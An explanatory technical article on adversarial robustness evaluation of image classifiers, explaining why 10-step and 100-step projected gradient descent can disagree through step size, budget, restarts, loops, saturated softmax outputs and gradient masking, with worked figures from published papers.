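# Attack strength and gradient masking in robustness evaluation: why 10-step and 100-step projected gradient descent can disagree

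## How an attack measures robustness

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its input. Most of the research deals with neural networks that classify images. To measure a network's robustness, researchers attack it with a program that searches for a small change to each test image that makes the network err. They then count the images for which the program finds no such change. The count depends on both the network and how well the program searches. The most widely used program, projected gradient descent (PGD), searches in steps, and on the same network it can give a lower count after 100 steps than after 10.

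### Threat models, norm balls and budgets

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning system produce a wrong output. In an early demonstration, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shifted the values in a photograph by 0.007 each, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, then put the photograph in a different class. The paper's explanation is that many tiny changes add up. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of n input values. If each value moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, and the weights have average magnitude m, the score rises by ε·m·n. For a fixed ε, this rise grows with n, and even a small photograph has thousands of values.

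A result like this is meaningful only if the attacker works under limits, since anyone can change a classifier's answer by replacing the whole picture. A threat model sets those limits by stating which changes the attacker may make to an input and what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defences, adds the attacker's goal, which may be to cause any wrong answer or a particular one. PGD is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters.

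The allowed changes usually form a ball around the original image x, the set of all images z within a distance ε of it. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and it has a meaning only together with a norm, the rule for measuring distance. Two norms dominate:

- ℓ∞: the largest change to any single value, max |zᵢ − xᵢ|
- ℓ2: the ordinary Euclidean distance, √Σ(zᵢ − xᵢ)²

The most familiar budget is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets every colour value change at once by up to 8 levels in either direction, about 3% of the full range. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colours each, or 3,072 values. If every value changes by the full 8/255, the new image is 8/255 × √3072 ≈ 1.74 from the original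 in the ℓ2 norm. An ℓ2 ball of that radius contains the whole ℓ∞ ball, but it also contains images in which one value has changed from 0 to 1 (an ℓ2 distance of 1) and the rest are unchanged. Figures for different norms therefore measure robustness to different sets of changes, even when the budgets look alike.

Carlini and colleagues concede that norm balls are a poor model of real attackers, who have no reason to stay within them. They still defend testing within norm balls, arguing that a model that fails in such a small, well-defined set will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too, though a model that succeeds there may still fail outside it.

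### The search as a maximisation problem

Misclassification is a yes-or-no matter, so it offers no slope for a search to follow. Attackers put a surrogate loss in its place, a differentiable quantity that tends to rise as the model gets closer to an error. The usual choice is cross-entropy, L = −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the true class. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, state the attacker's problem in this form:

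maximise L(f(z), y) over all images z in the ball around x

Here f is the model and y the true class. The surrogate, cross-entropy, only partly determines whether the model classifies an input correctly. With ten classes, a cross-entropy above log 10 ≈ 2.30 means that p, the probability of the true class, is below one tenth, so some other class has a higher probability and the model is wrong. A cross-entropy below log 2 ≈ 0.69 means that the true class has more than half the probability, so the model is right. Between these two values, the model can be right or wrong at the same loss.

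For a deep network nobody can solve this problem exactly. What the attacker can compute cheaply is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for each colour value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The simplest attack uses it once. Goodfellow and colleagues approximated the loss around x by a linear function, and the best move for a linear function inside an ℓ∞ ball is to push every value to the limit in the direction of its gradient:

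z = x + ε · sign(∇L)

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It finds the exact worst case for logistic regression, a linear model with two classes. For neural networks it only approximates the worst case, but the approximation is often good enough. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to make one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

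The gradient at x describes the loss only near x, however, and the loss of a deep network can bend a good deal before the edge of the ball. PGD takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took up an iterated version of FGSM from earlier work by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio and made it the centre of both their tests and their training. In the ℓ∞ norm it runs as follows, with N the number of steps and α the step size:

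```
input: image x0 with true class y, model f, loss L, ε, α, N

x ← x0 + random noise, each entry between −ε and +ε
x ← clip x to [0, 1]
repeat N times:
    g ← gradient of L(f(x), y) with respect to x
    x ← x + α · sign(g)
    x ← clip x to [x0 − ε, x0 + ε]     (projection onto the ball)
    x ← clip x to [0, 1]               (still a valid image)
success if f(x) gives a class other than y
```

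In the ℓ∞ norm, the projection limits each colour value separately. If a value starts at 100 on the 0–255 scale and the budget is 8, it must stay between 92 and 108, so if a step takes it to 109, the projection moves it back to 108. For ℓ2 attacks, the step follows the gradient itself instead of its signs, and the projection moves the whole image back towards x0 until it lies within the radius. FGSM is the ℓ∞ attack with N = 1, α = ε and no random start.

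The random start can help the search avoid getting stuck near the original image. An attacker can also run the procedure several times from different starting points, called random restarts, and count the attack as successful if any run succeeds. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so 100 steps take ten times as much computation as 10, and 10 steps with ten restarts take as much as 100 steps without restarts.

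### Robust accuracy as an upper bound

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which it correctly classifies every point in the surrounding ball. An attack instead measures the share of test inputs for which it finds no misclassified point, so it can overestimate the true robust accuracy but never underestimate it.

A successful attack produces an image, and anyone can check that it lies within the budget and that the model misclassifies it. That check proves the weakness, however crude the attack was. A failed attack rules out only the few points it visited. A single run of 10-step PGD visits eleven points in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and an adversarial example may lie elsewhere within the budget. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

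Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put the same point in terms of loss. They write L(θ) for the model's expected loss under the worst change in the ball and L̂(θ, f) for its expected loss under the changes that a particular attack f finds. They call the difference, L(θ) − L̂(θ, f), the model's obscurity to that attack, and it is never negative. By contrast, a random sample of test images can make ordinary test accuracy look too high or too low, and a larger sample shrinks the error. More test images don't reduce obscurity, because the attack can only underestimate the worst-case loss on each one. Only a better attack reduces it. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) likewise observe in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* that stronger attacks give tighter bounds.

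The bound can be loose, as a case mentioned by Mądry and colleagues shows. An earlier paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban had reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.7, with pixel values between 0 and 1. An attacker who may move every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The best any classifier can then do is name one class every time, so the 70% reflected the attack's weakness. At ordinary budgets, an attacker can't turn every image grey, so evaluators can't detect a weak attack this way.

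Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because it means that no attack works, which no list of failed attacks can prove. Researchers can sometimes also compute a certified lower bound on robustness, which is the share of inputs they have proved free of adversarial examples. For most models, they have only the upper bound that attacks provide.

### Adversarial training and gradient masking

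Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples that an attack generates during training. In Mądry and colleagues' version, PGD looks for the change to an image that raises the loss most, and training then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the changed image.

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients do not lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist. Such a model gets a high score against PGD but may be no more robust than an undefended one.

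The second term comes from Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, who used it for a category of defences: those that leave the attacker without a useful gradient, for instance by putting a nearest-neighbour classifier in place of a neural network. They got round such defences by training a substitute model on the defended model's answers and attacking the substitute. Many of the resulting images fooled the original as well, so the adversarial examples had been there all along. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, widened the meaning. They found masking in networks whose makers had set out to do something else, namely adversarial training with a one-step attack. Since then the term has covered a property that a model can have by accident, which matters a great deal for measurement, because the people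 who test a model may have no reason to suspect it. (The "obfuscated gradients" of Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, are a kind of gradient masking.)

### Where 10 and 20 steps came from

Mądry and colleagues used different settings for their two datasets. On MNIST they trained and tested at ε = 0.3 with 40 steps of size 0.01, and for harder tests they went up to 100 steps and 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10 they trained with 7 steps of size 2 at ε = 8, both on the 0–255 scale, and their hardest PGD test had 20 steps of the same size. These are their results for the two adversarially trained networks under white-box attack:

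| Dataset | Attack | Steps | Restarts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | none | – | – | 98.8% |
| | FGSM | 1 | – | 95.6% |
| | PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| | PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| | PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| | PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | none | – | – | 87.3% |
| | FGSM | 1 | – | 56.1% |
| | PGD | 7 | not given | 50.0% |
| | PGD | 20 | not given | 45.8% |

Different step counts gave different results from the start. Going from 7 to 20 steps lowered accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 by 4.2 percentage points. On MNIST, 20 restarts lowered accuracy more than 60 extra steps did, but required 800 gradient computations per image instead of 100.

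Mądry and colleagues support their choice of 20 steps by reporting that other settings did not lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 significantly further. In individual runs, the loss levelled off after a small number of steps. When they started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few images, the final losses clustered tightly. From these results they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, though they allowed that their method could have missed isolated maxima with much higher loss. Their evidence covers networks with ordinary training and networks they trained against PGD, so it may not apply to defences built in other ways.

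Their tables give the number of steps in a separate column, next to the restarts where these varied, rather than using the labels "PGD-10" and "PGD-20", which seem to have come into use later as shorthand. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) uses the 10-step setting, with steps of 2/255, by adding three steps to the attack of Mądry and colleagues. The paper makes no great claim for this attack, which was good enough for a study of overfitting that did not need the strongest one possible. *Adversarial Defense via Image Denoising with Chaotic Encryption* (2022) uses the general form "PGD-q" for q steps from a random start, and gives α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255 separately.

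A name like "PGD-20" specifies only the number of steps. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), it means 20 steps of size 0.25ε with three restarts, and an image counts as robust only if all three fail to fool the model. Mądry and colleagues used the same ratio of step size to budget on CIFAR-10, but an attack with three restarts can use up to three times as many gradient computations as a single 20-step run with the same name. Croce and Hein call it misleading to judge an attack's strength by its number of iterations, because with a fixed step size the loss tends to level off early, often below the value that a better search would reach.

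Suppose a model keeps 50% accuracy under PGD-10 and 45% under PGD-100, with everything else equal. The 10-step figure was too high, and the true robust accuracy is at most 45%, but the two numbers don't show how far below 45% it might be. If the model's gradients point the right way, ten steps may simply have been too few, and 45% could be close to the truth. If the gradients are a poor guide, the longer run may have found only a few of the adversarial examples that the shorter one missed, and the true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 45%.

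## What the number of steps, the step size and the budget do

Ten steps can be too few even for a model whose gradients all point the right way. In an ℓ∞ attack, each step moves a colour value by the step size α, or by less if the projection shortens the step, so N steps move it by at most Nα. Whether that is far enough depends on the budget and on where the value starts.

### How far an attack can travel

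In a linear model, the best direction to move each colour value never changes, so the worst image in the ball has every value at its limit, either ε above or ε below the original. The ℓ∞ ball is a cube and these limits are its faces, so the attack has to move every value to the correct face.

A random start places each value uniformly between its two faces, so its distance to the correct face is anything from 0 to 2ε. Ten steps of ε/10 cover a distance of ε, so half the values reach that face and the other half stop short by ε/2 on average. The attack therefore achieves only three quarters of the rise in score that the budget allows. Without the random start, every value would begin at distance ε and reach the face on the last step.

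In general, a share Nα/2ε of the values can arrive (all of them once Nα reaches 2ε), and the average distance left is ε(1 − Nα/2ε)². The MNIST row and the 7-step row below use the settings of Mądry and colleagues:

| Attack | Distance covered | Width of the ball | Values that can arrive | Average distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps of ε/10 | ε | 2ε | 50% | 0.25ε |
| MNIST, 40 steps of 0.01, ε = 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 67% | 0.11ε |
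| CIFAR-10, 7 steps of 2/255, ε = 8/255 | 14/255 | 16/255 | 88% | 0.02ε |
| CIFAR-10, 10 steps of 2/255, ε = 8/255 | 20/255 | 16/255 | 100% | 0 |
| 100 steps of ε/10 | 10ε | 2ε | 100% | 0 |

At ε = 8/255, "PGD-10" can mean ten steps of ε/10 or ten steps of 2/255. Steps of ε/10 move each input value by at most ε in total, so from a uniform random start, about half the values can't reach the side of the ball the attack is pushing them toward. Steps of 2/255 can move each value by up to 20/255, which is more than the ball's full width of 16/255.

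The MNIST row overstates the problem because it doesn't account for the limits on valid pixel values. A black pixel has the value 0 and can't go lower, so it can only move between 0 and 0.3, and 40 steps of 0.01 can cover 0.4. Most pixels in an image of a handwritten digit are black or nearly black. The 1.4-point drop in MNIST accuracy with 100 steps therefore probably had little to do with how far the attack could move each pixel.

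Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, counted how many values had reached their limits after each step, on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255:

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values at the limit | 31.7% | 52.5% | 74.5% | 78.1% | 83.2% | 85.0% | 86.9% |
| Robust accuracy | 65.5% | 52.8% | 46.7% | 44.9% | 43.8% | 43.4% | 43.2% |

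Most of the fall in accuracy came in the first three steps, while many values were still reaching a face. The counts also show that the linear model becomes inaccurate within four steps. The first step brought 31.7% of the values to a face, so by the formula above it was about 0.63ε long. If the later steps were the same length, four steps would have brought every value to its face unless some changed direction. Only 78.1% were there after four steps, so some must have changed direction.

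The shortfall is larger in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026). The paper attacked a small neural network that detects intrusions in network-traffic records and averaged its accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30. One-step FGSM lowered the average to 0.713, but ten-step PGD with α = 0.01 lowered it only to 0.761, so the attack with more steps was weaker. With longer steps, the PGD average fell to 0.724 (α = 0.02), 0.679 (α = 0.05) and 0.674 (α = 0.10).

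Rajhans and Khawarev say PGD did worse than FGSM because of clipping at small budgets. Ten of their 0.01 steps add up to 0.10, though they take the total to be 0.30, the largest budget. At small budgets, values therefore reach the limit early and stay near it, but at budgets above 0.10, which make up two thirds of the range, a run from the original input can't reach the limit. PGD overtook FGSM at α = 0.05, the first step size tested at which ten steps cover the largest budget. These are single runs, but the pattern fits well with the explanation that smaller steps cover too little distance. Rajhans and Khawarev also call the effect specific to normalised tabular data, although the arithmetic is the same for any kind of data. Their remedy of setting α to ε/N at each budget is only just enough, because values starting from the original input reach the limit only if every step moves toward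 it.

### Steps in the wrong direction

In a deep network the best direction for one colour value can change as the other values move, so some steps take a value away from the face where it will finally need to be. Suppose that a fraction f of the steps go the wrong way. Then N(1 − f) steps go forward and Nf go back, and the net distance is

Nα(1 − 2f)

With f = 0.25 and α = ε/10, ten steps gain 0.5ε on average, enough for a quarter of the values to reach their faces of the ball from a random start. A hundred steps would gain 5ε, more than twice the width of the ball, so the values reach their faces from any starting point. Three steps in four go the right way in both runs, so the gradients are informative, and PGD-10 falls short only because it stops too early.

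Setting the net distance equal to 2ε gives the number of steps that a value needs, on average, to cross the whole ball:

N = 2ε / (α(1 − 2f))

For α = ε/10, crossing the ball takes 20 steps if none go the wrong way, 40 at f = 0.25, 100 at f = 0.4 and 200 at f = 0.45. At f = 0.5 the value has no average drift in either direction, and extra steps don't help. Carlini and colleagues give a similar rule of thumb, that the number of steps needed is roughly proportional to the budget and inversely proportional to the step size. They also estimate that attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps of size 1/255. Sixteen such steps would cross the ball in a straight line, so the estimate allows for many reversals and detours.

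A value that has reached its face doesn't stay there either. If each step independently has a one-in-four chance of going in the wrong direction, the value is at the face two thirds of the time, and its average distance from the face is half a step. That distance is a negligible 0.05ε when α = ε/10, but 0.25ε when α = ε/2, which is as large as the average shortfall of the ten short steps in the first table.

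### Steps that are too large or too small

Long steps also overshoot when the loss is highest between the two faces. Suppose that, for one colour value, the loss peaks 4.7 levels above the original on the 0–255 scale. An attack that starts from the original with steps of 2 levels moves the value to 2, 4, 6, 4, 6 and so on, never closer than 0.7 levels to the peak. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so its steps don't shrink as the slope flattens near the peak. Steps of 0.2 would bring the value within 0.1 of the peak, but this would take 23 steps, and after ten the value would have reached only 2.

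Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, showed that this happens to whole images. With a fixed model and a fixed step size, the next image depends only on the current one. If PGD returns to an image it has already visited, it repeats the same loop forever, and further steps produce no new images. Doldo and colleagues looked for such loops in attacks of up to 1,000 steps of ε/4 on twelve publicly available robust models. Many loops alternated between two images on the surface of the ball. They attribute this to the loss rising towards a point outside the ball, so that the projection holds some values at their limits while the others jump back and forth across the best available position.

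On eight of the twelve models, the attack entered a loop within 88 steps for at least half the images that resisted it. For those images, PGD-100 and PGD-1000 give the same result. On two models for CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, the attack had not begun to repeat after 1,000 steps for more than half the resisting images. A loop shows only that more steps in the same run won't help; a run with a smaller step size or another starting point may still succeed.

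*Geometry Is Not Robustness* reports that the loss levelled off before the last of 20 steps, and takes this as a sign that 20 steps were enough for approximate convergence. The steps could cover 5ε, so distance did not limit the attack. But the loss also stops rising when an attack enters a loop, so a flat curve doesn't show whether the attack has found the best point or is jumping around it.

Very small steps can fail in two ways. The run may end before it reaches a peak, as with the ten steps of 0.01, or it may climb the nearest small peak and stay there. Suppose the loss has a low peak at 2 levels, a dip at 3 and a much higher peak at 7. A run from 0 with steps of 0.1 stops at the low peak, because any step past it lowers the loss and the next gradient points back. One step of 4 would clear the dip. Croce and Hein describe the choice of step size as a trade-off between exploring the ball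 and maximising the loss locally. They add that no fixed step size guarantees convergence, even on a problem with a single peak. Their variant, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compared fixed step sizes from ε down to ε/75 in 150-step runs and settled on ε/10 for ℓ∞ attacks and ε/4 for ℓ2. Even steps of ε/75 can cross an ℓ∞ ball in 150 steps if they all go in the same direction, so limited range can't fully explain why the shortest steps did worse.

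The best step size also depends on N, since a short run needs larger steps to cover the distance and a long one can use smaller steps. The best attack depends on N too. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compared two attacks that combine each new gradient with earlier ones. In one set of tests, one attack was stronger up to about 200 steps and the other from about 400.

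### What restarts add

Once PGD has its starting point, the rest of the run is fixed. If that point leads toward a local maximum of the loss with no adversarial example along the way, extra steps usually only bring the run closer to that maximum. Restarting from a different point gives the attack another chance. If a tenth of the starting points around an image lead to an adversarial example, one run succeeds with probability 0.1, ten independent runs succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, and twenty with probability of about 0.88.

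Mądry and colleagues found many such peaks around each image they studied. The peaks were about as far apart as randomly chosen points in the ball, and the loss dipped along the straight line between two of them. Their heights were similar, however, which limits how much an attack can gain by reaching another one. How much restarts help varies from model to model. Twenty restarts lowered the MNIST network's accuracy under 40-step PGD by 2.8 points. On seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, Doldo and colleagues ran up to 500 steps per image and jumped to a new random point whenever the attack entered a loop. This lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points compared with a single run.

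Restarts can't make up for runs that are too short. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so differences in their random starting positions average out, and ten steps of ε/10 leave almost exactly half the values short of their face of the ε-box every time. The share that arrives has a standard deviation of only 0.9 percentage points. Ten restarts therefore produce ten different images with nearly the same shortfall, and they take as much computation as one 100-step run, which would bring every value to its face.

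### When extra steps can make an attack look weaker

Suppose an evaluator runs PGD-10 and PGD-100 on a deterministic model, from the same starting point and with the same α. The first ten steps are identical, so PGD-100 produces every image that PGD-10 does, and then 90 more. If the evaluator counts an attack as successful when any of these images fools the model, PGD-100 succeeds wherever PGD-10 does, and measured robust accuracy can't be higher under PGD-100 than under PGD-10.

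Plain PGD, though, tests only its final image. Suppose that the model in the earlier example, where the colour value jumps between 4 and 6, errs only when the value is above 5.5. (The loss can still peak at 4.7, since cross-entropy only partly determines whether the model errs.) The attack finds an adversarial example on its third step and loses it on the fourth. PGD-11 ends on 6 and succeeds. PGD-10 and PGD-100 both end on 4, so the evaluator records the image as robust. Keeping the image with the highest loss would not help here, since 4 is closer to the peak than 6 is, so the evaluator has to test for misclassification at every step.

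Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues reported in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) that the PGD code in the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last image even when an earlier one had fooled the model. When they repeated the original tests of two published defences, on 100 images each, the attack discarded an adversarial example on 23% of the images for one defence and 33% for the other. Both defences make the loss erratic, so an attack that fools the model at one step can easily fail to fool it at the next. Four years later, Doldo and colleagues reported that Foolbox, CleverHans and ART still did not check for success during the run.

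Changing α along with N also removes the guarantee. Many evaluators shorten the steps as they add more, for instance by setting α = ε/N. Ten steps of ε/10 and a hundred steps of ε/100 then both cover a total distance of ε. If a quarter of the steps go in the wrong direction, both runs make net progress of 0.5ε, though the longer one takes ten times the computation. The longer run also visits different images, so it may miss an adversarial example that the shorter run found. Two runs from different random starts can differ in the same way, although most of these differences average out over a large test set.

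### Why a larger budget can seem safer

True robust accuracy can't rise as ε grows. A ball of radius 8/255 contains the ball of radius 4/255 around the same image, so every adversarial example in the smaller ball is also in the larger one.

Measured robust accuracy can rise with the budget, because changing the budget changes the search. Suppose that a model errs only when one colour value is between 3 and 5 levels above the original, and that the loss keeps rising up to 8 levels. FGSM at ε = 4 raises the value by 4 levels and succeeds. At ε = 8 it raises the value by 8 levels, skips the adversarial examples, and fails. PGD at ε = 8 with α = ε/4 passes through 4 on its way to 8, but still fails if only the last image is checked. Carlini and colleagues advise treating any drop in the success rate at a larger budget as a sign of a flawed attack. An evaluator who tests several budgets can prevent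 such drops by counting each adversarial example found at a smaller budget as a success at every larger one.

A lack of range produces a different pattern, in which the accuracy curve flattens as the budget grows. The model appears to withstand large budgets about as well as moderate ones because the attack can't travel far enough to use the extra room. On the linear model, a run from a random start that covers a distance T moves the values by T − T²/4ε on average, as long as T is no more than 2ε. For ten steps of 0.01, the average movement is 0.050 at ε = 0.05, 0.075 at ε = 0.10 and 0.092 at ε = 0.30, and it never exceeds 0.10 however large the budget.

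### The cost of steps and restarts

Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, so R runs of N steps take up to N × R pairs of passes per image. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a single run takes up to 100,000 pairs for PGD-10 and a million for PGD-100. Ten runs of PGD-100 take up to ten million.

Stopping at the first success saves many steps when the model is weak. Doldo and colleagues attacked twelve models, and the median successful attack took three steps on eleven of them and two on the other. Three steps of ε/4 from the original image are too short to reach the boundary of the ball. Nearly all the steps in a long attack are therefore taken on images that the model still classifies correctly. For one model on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, an attack of up to 1,000 steps per image took 29.1 million steps in total. Stopping whenever a loop appeared cut this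 to 2.7 million and gave exactly the same robust accuracy, 58.15%.

Adversarial training multiplies the computation because it attacks every training image again in every epoch, or full run through the training set. With K attack steps, each image takes K pairs of forward and backward passes for the attack and one more pair to update the model. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 100 epochs of ordinary training take 5 million pairs, training with 7-step PGD takes 40 million, and training with 100-step PGD would take 505 million. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarts within an epoch, since each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

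Testing with many steps adds little computation because it happens once, on fewer images than training. For a CIFAR-10 model trained for 100 epochs with 7-step PGD, running PGD-100 on the whole test set adds 2.5% to the computation used for training. Carlini and colleagues argue that few realistic limits on an attacker would allow 100 steps but not 1,000.

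## How gradient masking makes an attack fail

An attack with enough range still makes little or no progress if the gradient doesn't provide a usable direction. On some models, f, the share of steps in the wrong direction, is close to one half, so extra steps help little. On others, the gradient is exactly zero, and since sign(0) = 0, PGD stays where it is no matter how many steps it runs.

Athalye and colleagues sort the causes of gradient masking into three types. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because part of the model has no useful derivative or because the arithmetic is unstable. Stochastic gradients vary because of randomness in the model at test time. Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very deep computations, which shrink or inflate the gradient until it is useless. The umbrella term "obfuscated gradients" covers defences whose design makes masking unavoidable,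 but not networks that learn to mask gradients during training.

### Saturated outputs

A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit and written zᵢ. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). For an image of true class y, the cross-entropy is

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative of the second term with respect to zᵢ is pᵢ, and the first term adds −1 for the true class. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the image is

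∇L = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i

With two classes, the wrong class has probability 1 − p, where p is the probability of the true class, and the gradient simplifies to

∇L = (1 − p) ∇(z_wrong − z_true)

The difference of logits determines the gradient's direction, and 1 − p only scales its size. If the true class leads by a margin m, then 1 − p = 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at m = 20.

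In exact arithmetic this would not matter to an ℓ∞ attack, which uses only signs. But most networks run in single precision, where the largest number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸. A probability of 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ therefore rounds to exactly 1, and the term (p − 1)∇z_true disappears. The other term survives, because single precision can store much smaller numbers near 0 than it can distinguish near 1. The attack then raises the wrong class's logit and ignores what happens to the true class's. At much larger margins the second term rounds to zero as well:

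| Margin | 1 − p | True-class probability as stored | Wrong-class probability as stored | What is left of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 × 10⁻³ | 0.993 | 7 × 10⁻³ | both terms |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | wrong-class term |
| 36.6 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | wrong-class term |
| 97.8 | 3 × 10⁻⁴³ | 1 | 0 | nothing |

The last two margins come from *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacked undefended networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. On a ResNet-20, a small image classifier, trained on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, the first gradient was exactly zero for all 1,000 test images. On a simpler network, it was zero for all 500 filled bubbles but for none of the 500 empty ones. For the empty bubbles, the wrong class had an average probability of about 10⁻²¹, which was still large enough to give a non-zero gradient.

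The ResNet-20 kept 100% accuracy under a cross-entropy attack at every budget up to 255/255, a budget that lets the attacker replace the whole image. When the attack maximised the difference of logits instead, accuracy at 255/255 fell to 0%. At 8/255, accuracy was 100% under both attacks, so a masked result can be close to the true accuracy at one budget and far from it at another. *Busting the Paper Ballot* also warns against relying on a random start, because zero gradients are so common on these networks that the attack can reach another one after its first step.

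Croce and Hein isolated the effect by rescaling the logits of a CIFAR-10 model from Atzmon and co-authors, dividing them by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Dividing by a positive constant keeps the logits in the same order, so the four versions classify every image identically and have the same true robust accuracy. They ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy against each version, on 1,000 images at ε = 0.031, just under 8/255. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved very little. Rescaling alone made the same 100 steps far more effective.

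Their other tests show how large the error was. The model classifies 81.30% of unaltered test images correctly. One 100-step run of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 79.67%, while AutoAttack, their set of four attacks, left 40.22%. They also ran plain PGD with 100 steps and five restarts:

| Step size | Cross-entropy | Difference of logits |
|---|---|---|
| ε/10 | 78.94% | 40.37% |
| ε/4 | 78.94% | 40.28% |
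| 2ε | 78.94% | 42.30% |

A twentyfold change in step size made no difference with cross-entropy, as one would expect if the attack hardly ever left its starting points.

The difference between the logits of the best wrong class and the true class works as a loss because its gradient lacks the factor 1 − p. Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits ratio also divides by a gap between logits, so rescaling the logits doesn't change it. Another remedy keeps cross-entropy and rescales the logits at every step. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, choose the scale that makes the useful part of the gradient largest. With two classes, rescaling the margin from m to t gives that part the factor (t/m)/(1 + eᵗ), which peaks at t ≈ 1.28. On Atzmon's model, accuracy after 100 steps was 79.12% with ordinary cross-entropy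 and 40.12% with rescaling.

On 14 other CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, rescaling lowered measured accuracy by 0.6 to 3.2 points. Yu and colleagues attribute these gaps to rounding error too, but that is less convincing because, with ten classes, rescaling also changes how much weight each wrong class gets in the gradient. The attack would therefore take a different direction even in exact arithmetic.

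### Parts without a useful derivative

A saturated network has a useful gradient, but it is too small for the computer's floating-point numbers to represent. Higher precision doesn't help when the network contains a rounding operation, because the exact derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere.

Thermometer encoding, a defence that Athalye and colleagues broke, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the value usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips one digit. Athalye and colleagues classify this as a shattered gradient, a category that also covers numerical instability, which would include the saturated outputs above.

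One remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The forward pass, which computes the model's output, runs the defence unchanged. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, replaces the part of the defence that lacks a useful slope with a similar function that has one. If the defence cleans up an image before classifying it, the cleaned image resembles the original, so the simplest replacement is the identity function, which has slope 1.

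Suppose a defence rounds each colour value to the nearest multiple of 32, and a value starts at 107 with a budget of 8. The classifier receives 96. The rounding's exact derivative is zero, so ordinary PGD never moves the value. If the classifier's loss rises with its input, BPDA raises the value in steps of 2, to 109, 111 and then 113. The rounded value stays at 96 for the first two steps and jumps to 128 on the third, a change four times the budget.

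An attacker who also used the identity function in the forward pass would be attacking a different model, one that receives 113 when the real one receives 128. Athalye and colleagues found this approach far less effective than BPDA, and completely ineffective against one defence. With BPDA, they reduced the accuracy of a thermometer-encoded network without adversarial training to 0% at ε = 0.031, whereas the defence's original attack had left it at 50%.

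When an attack uses BPDA, the number of steps matters again, probably more than usual. Athalye and colleagues say that BPDA often needs more iterations because each approximate step is slightly off. If the approximation raises f from 0.25 to 0.4, the attack needs two and a half times as many steps to cross the ball. PGD-10 and PGD-100 could then differ widely even when both use BPDA.

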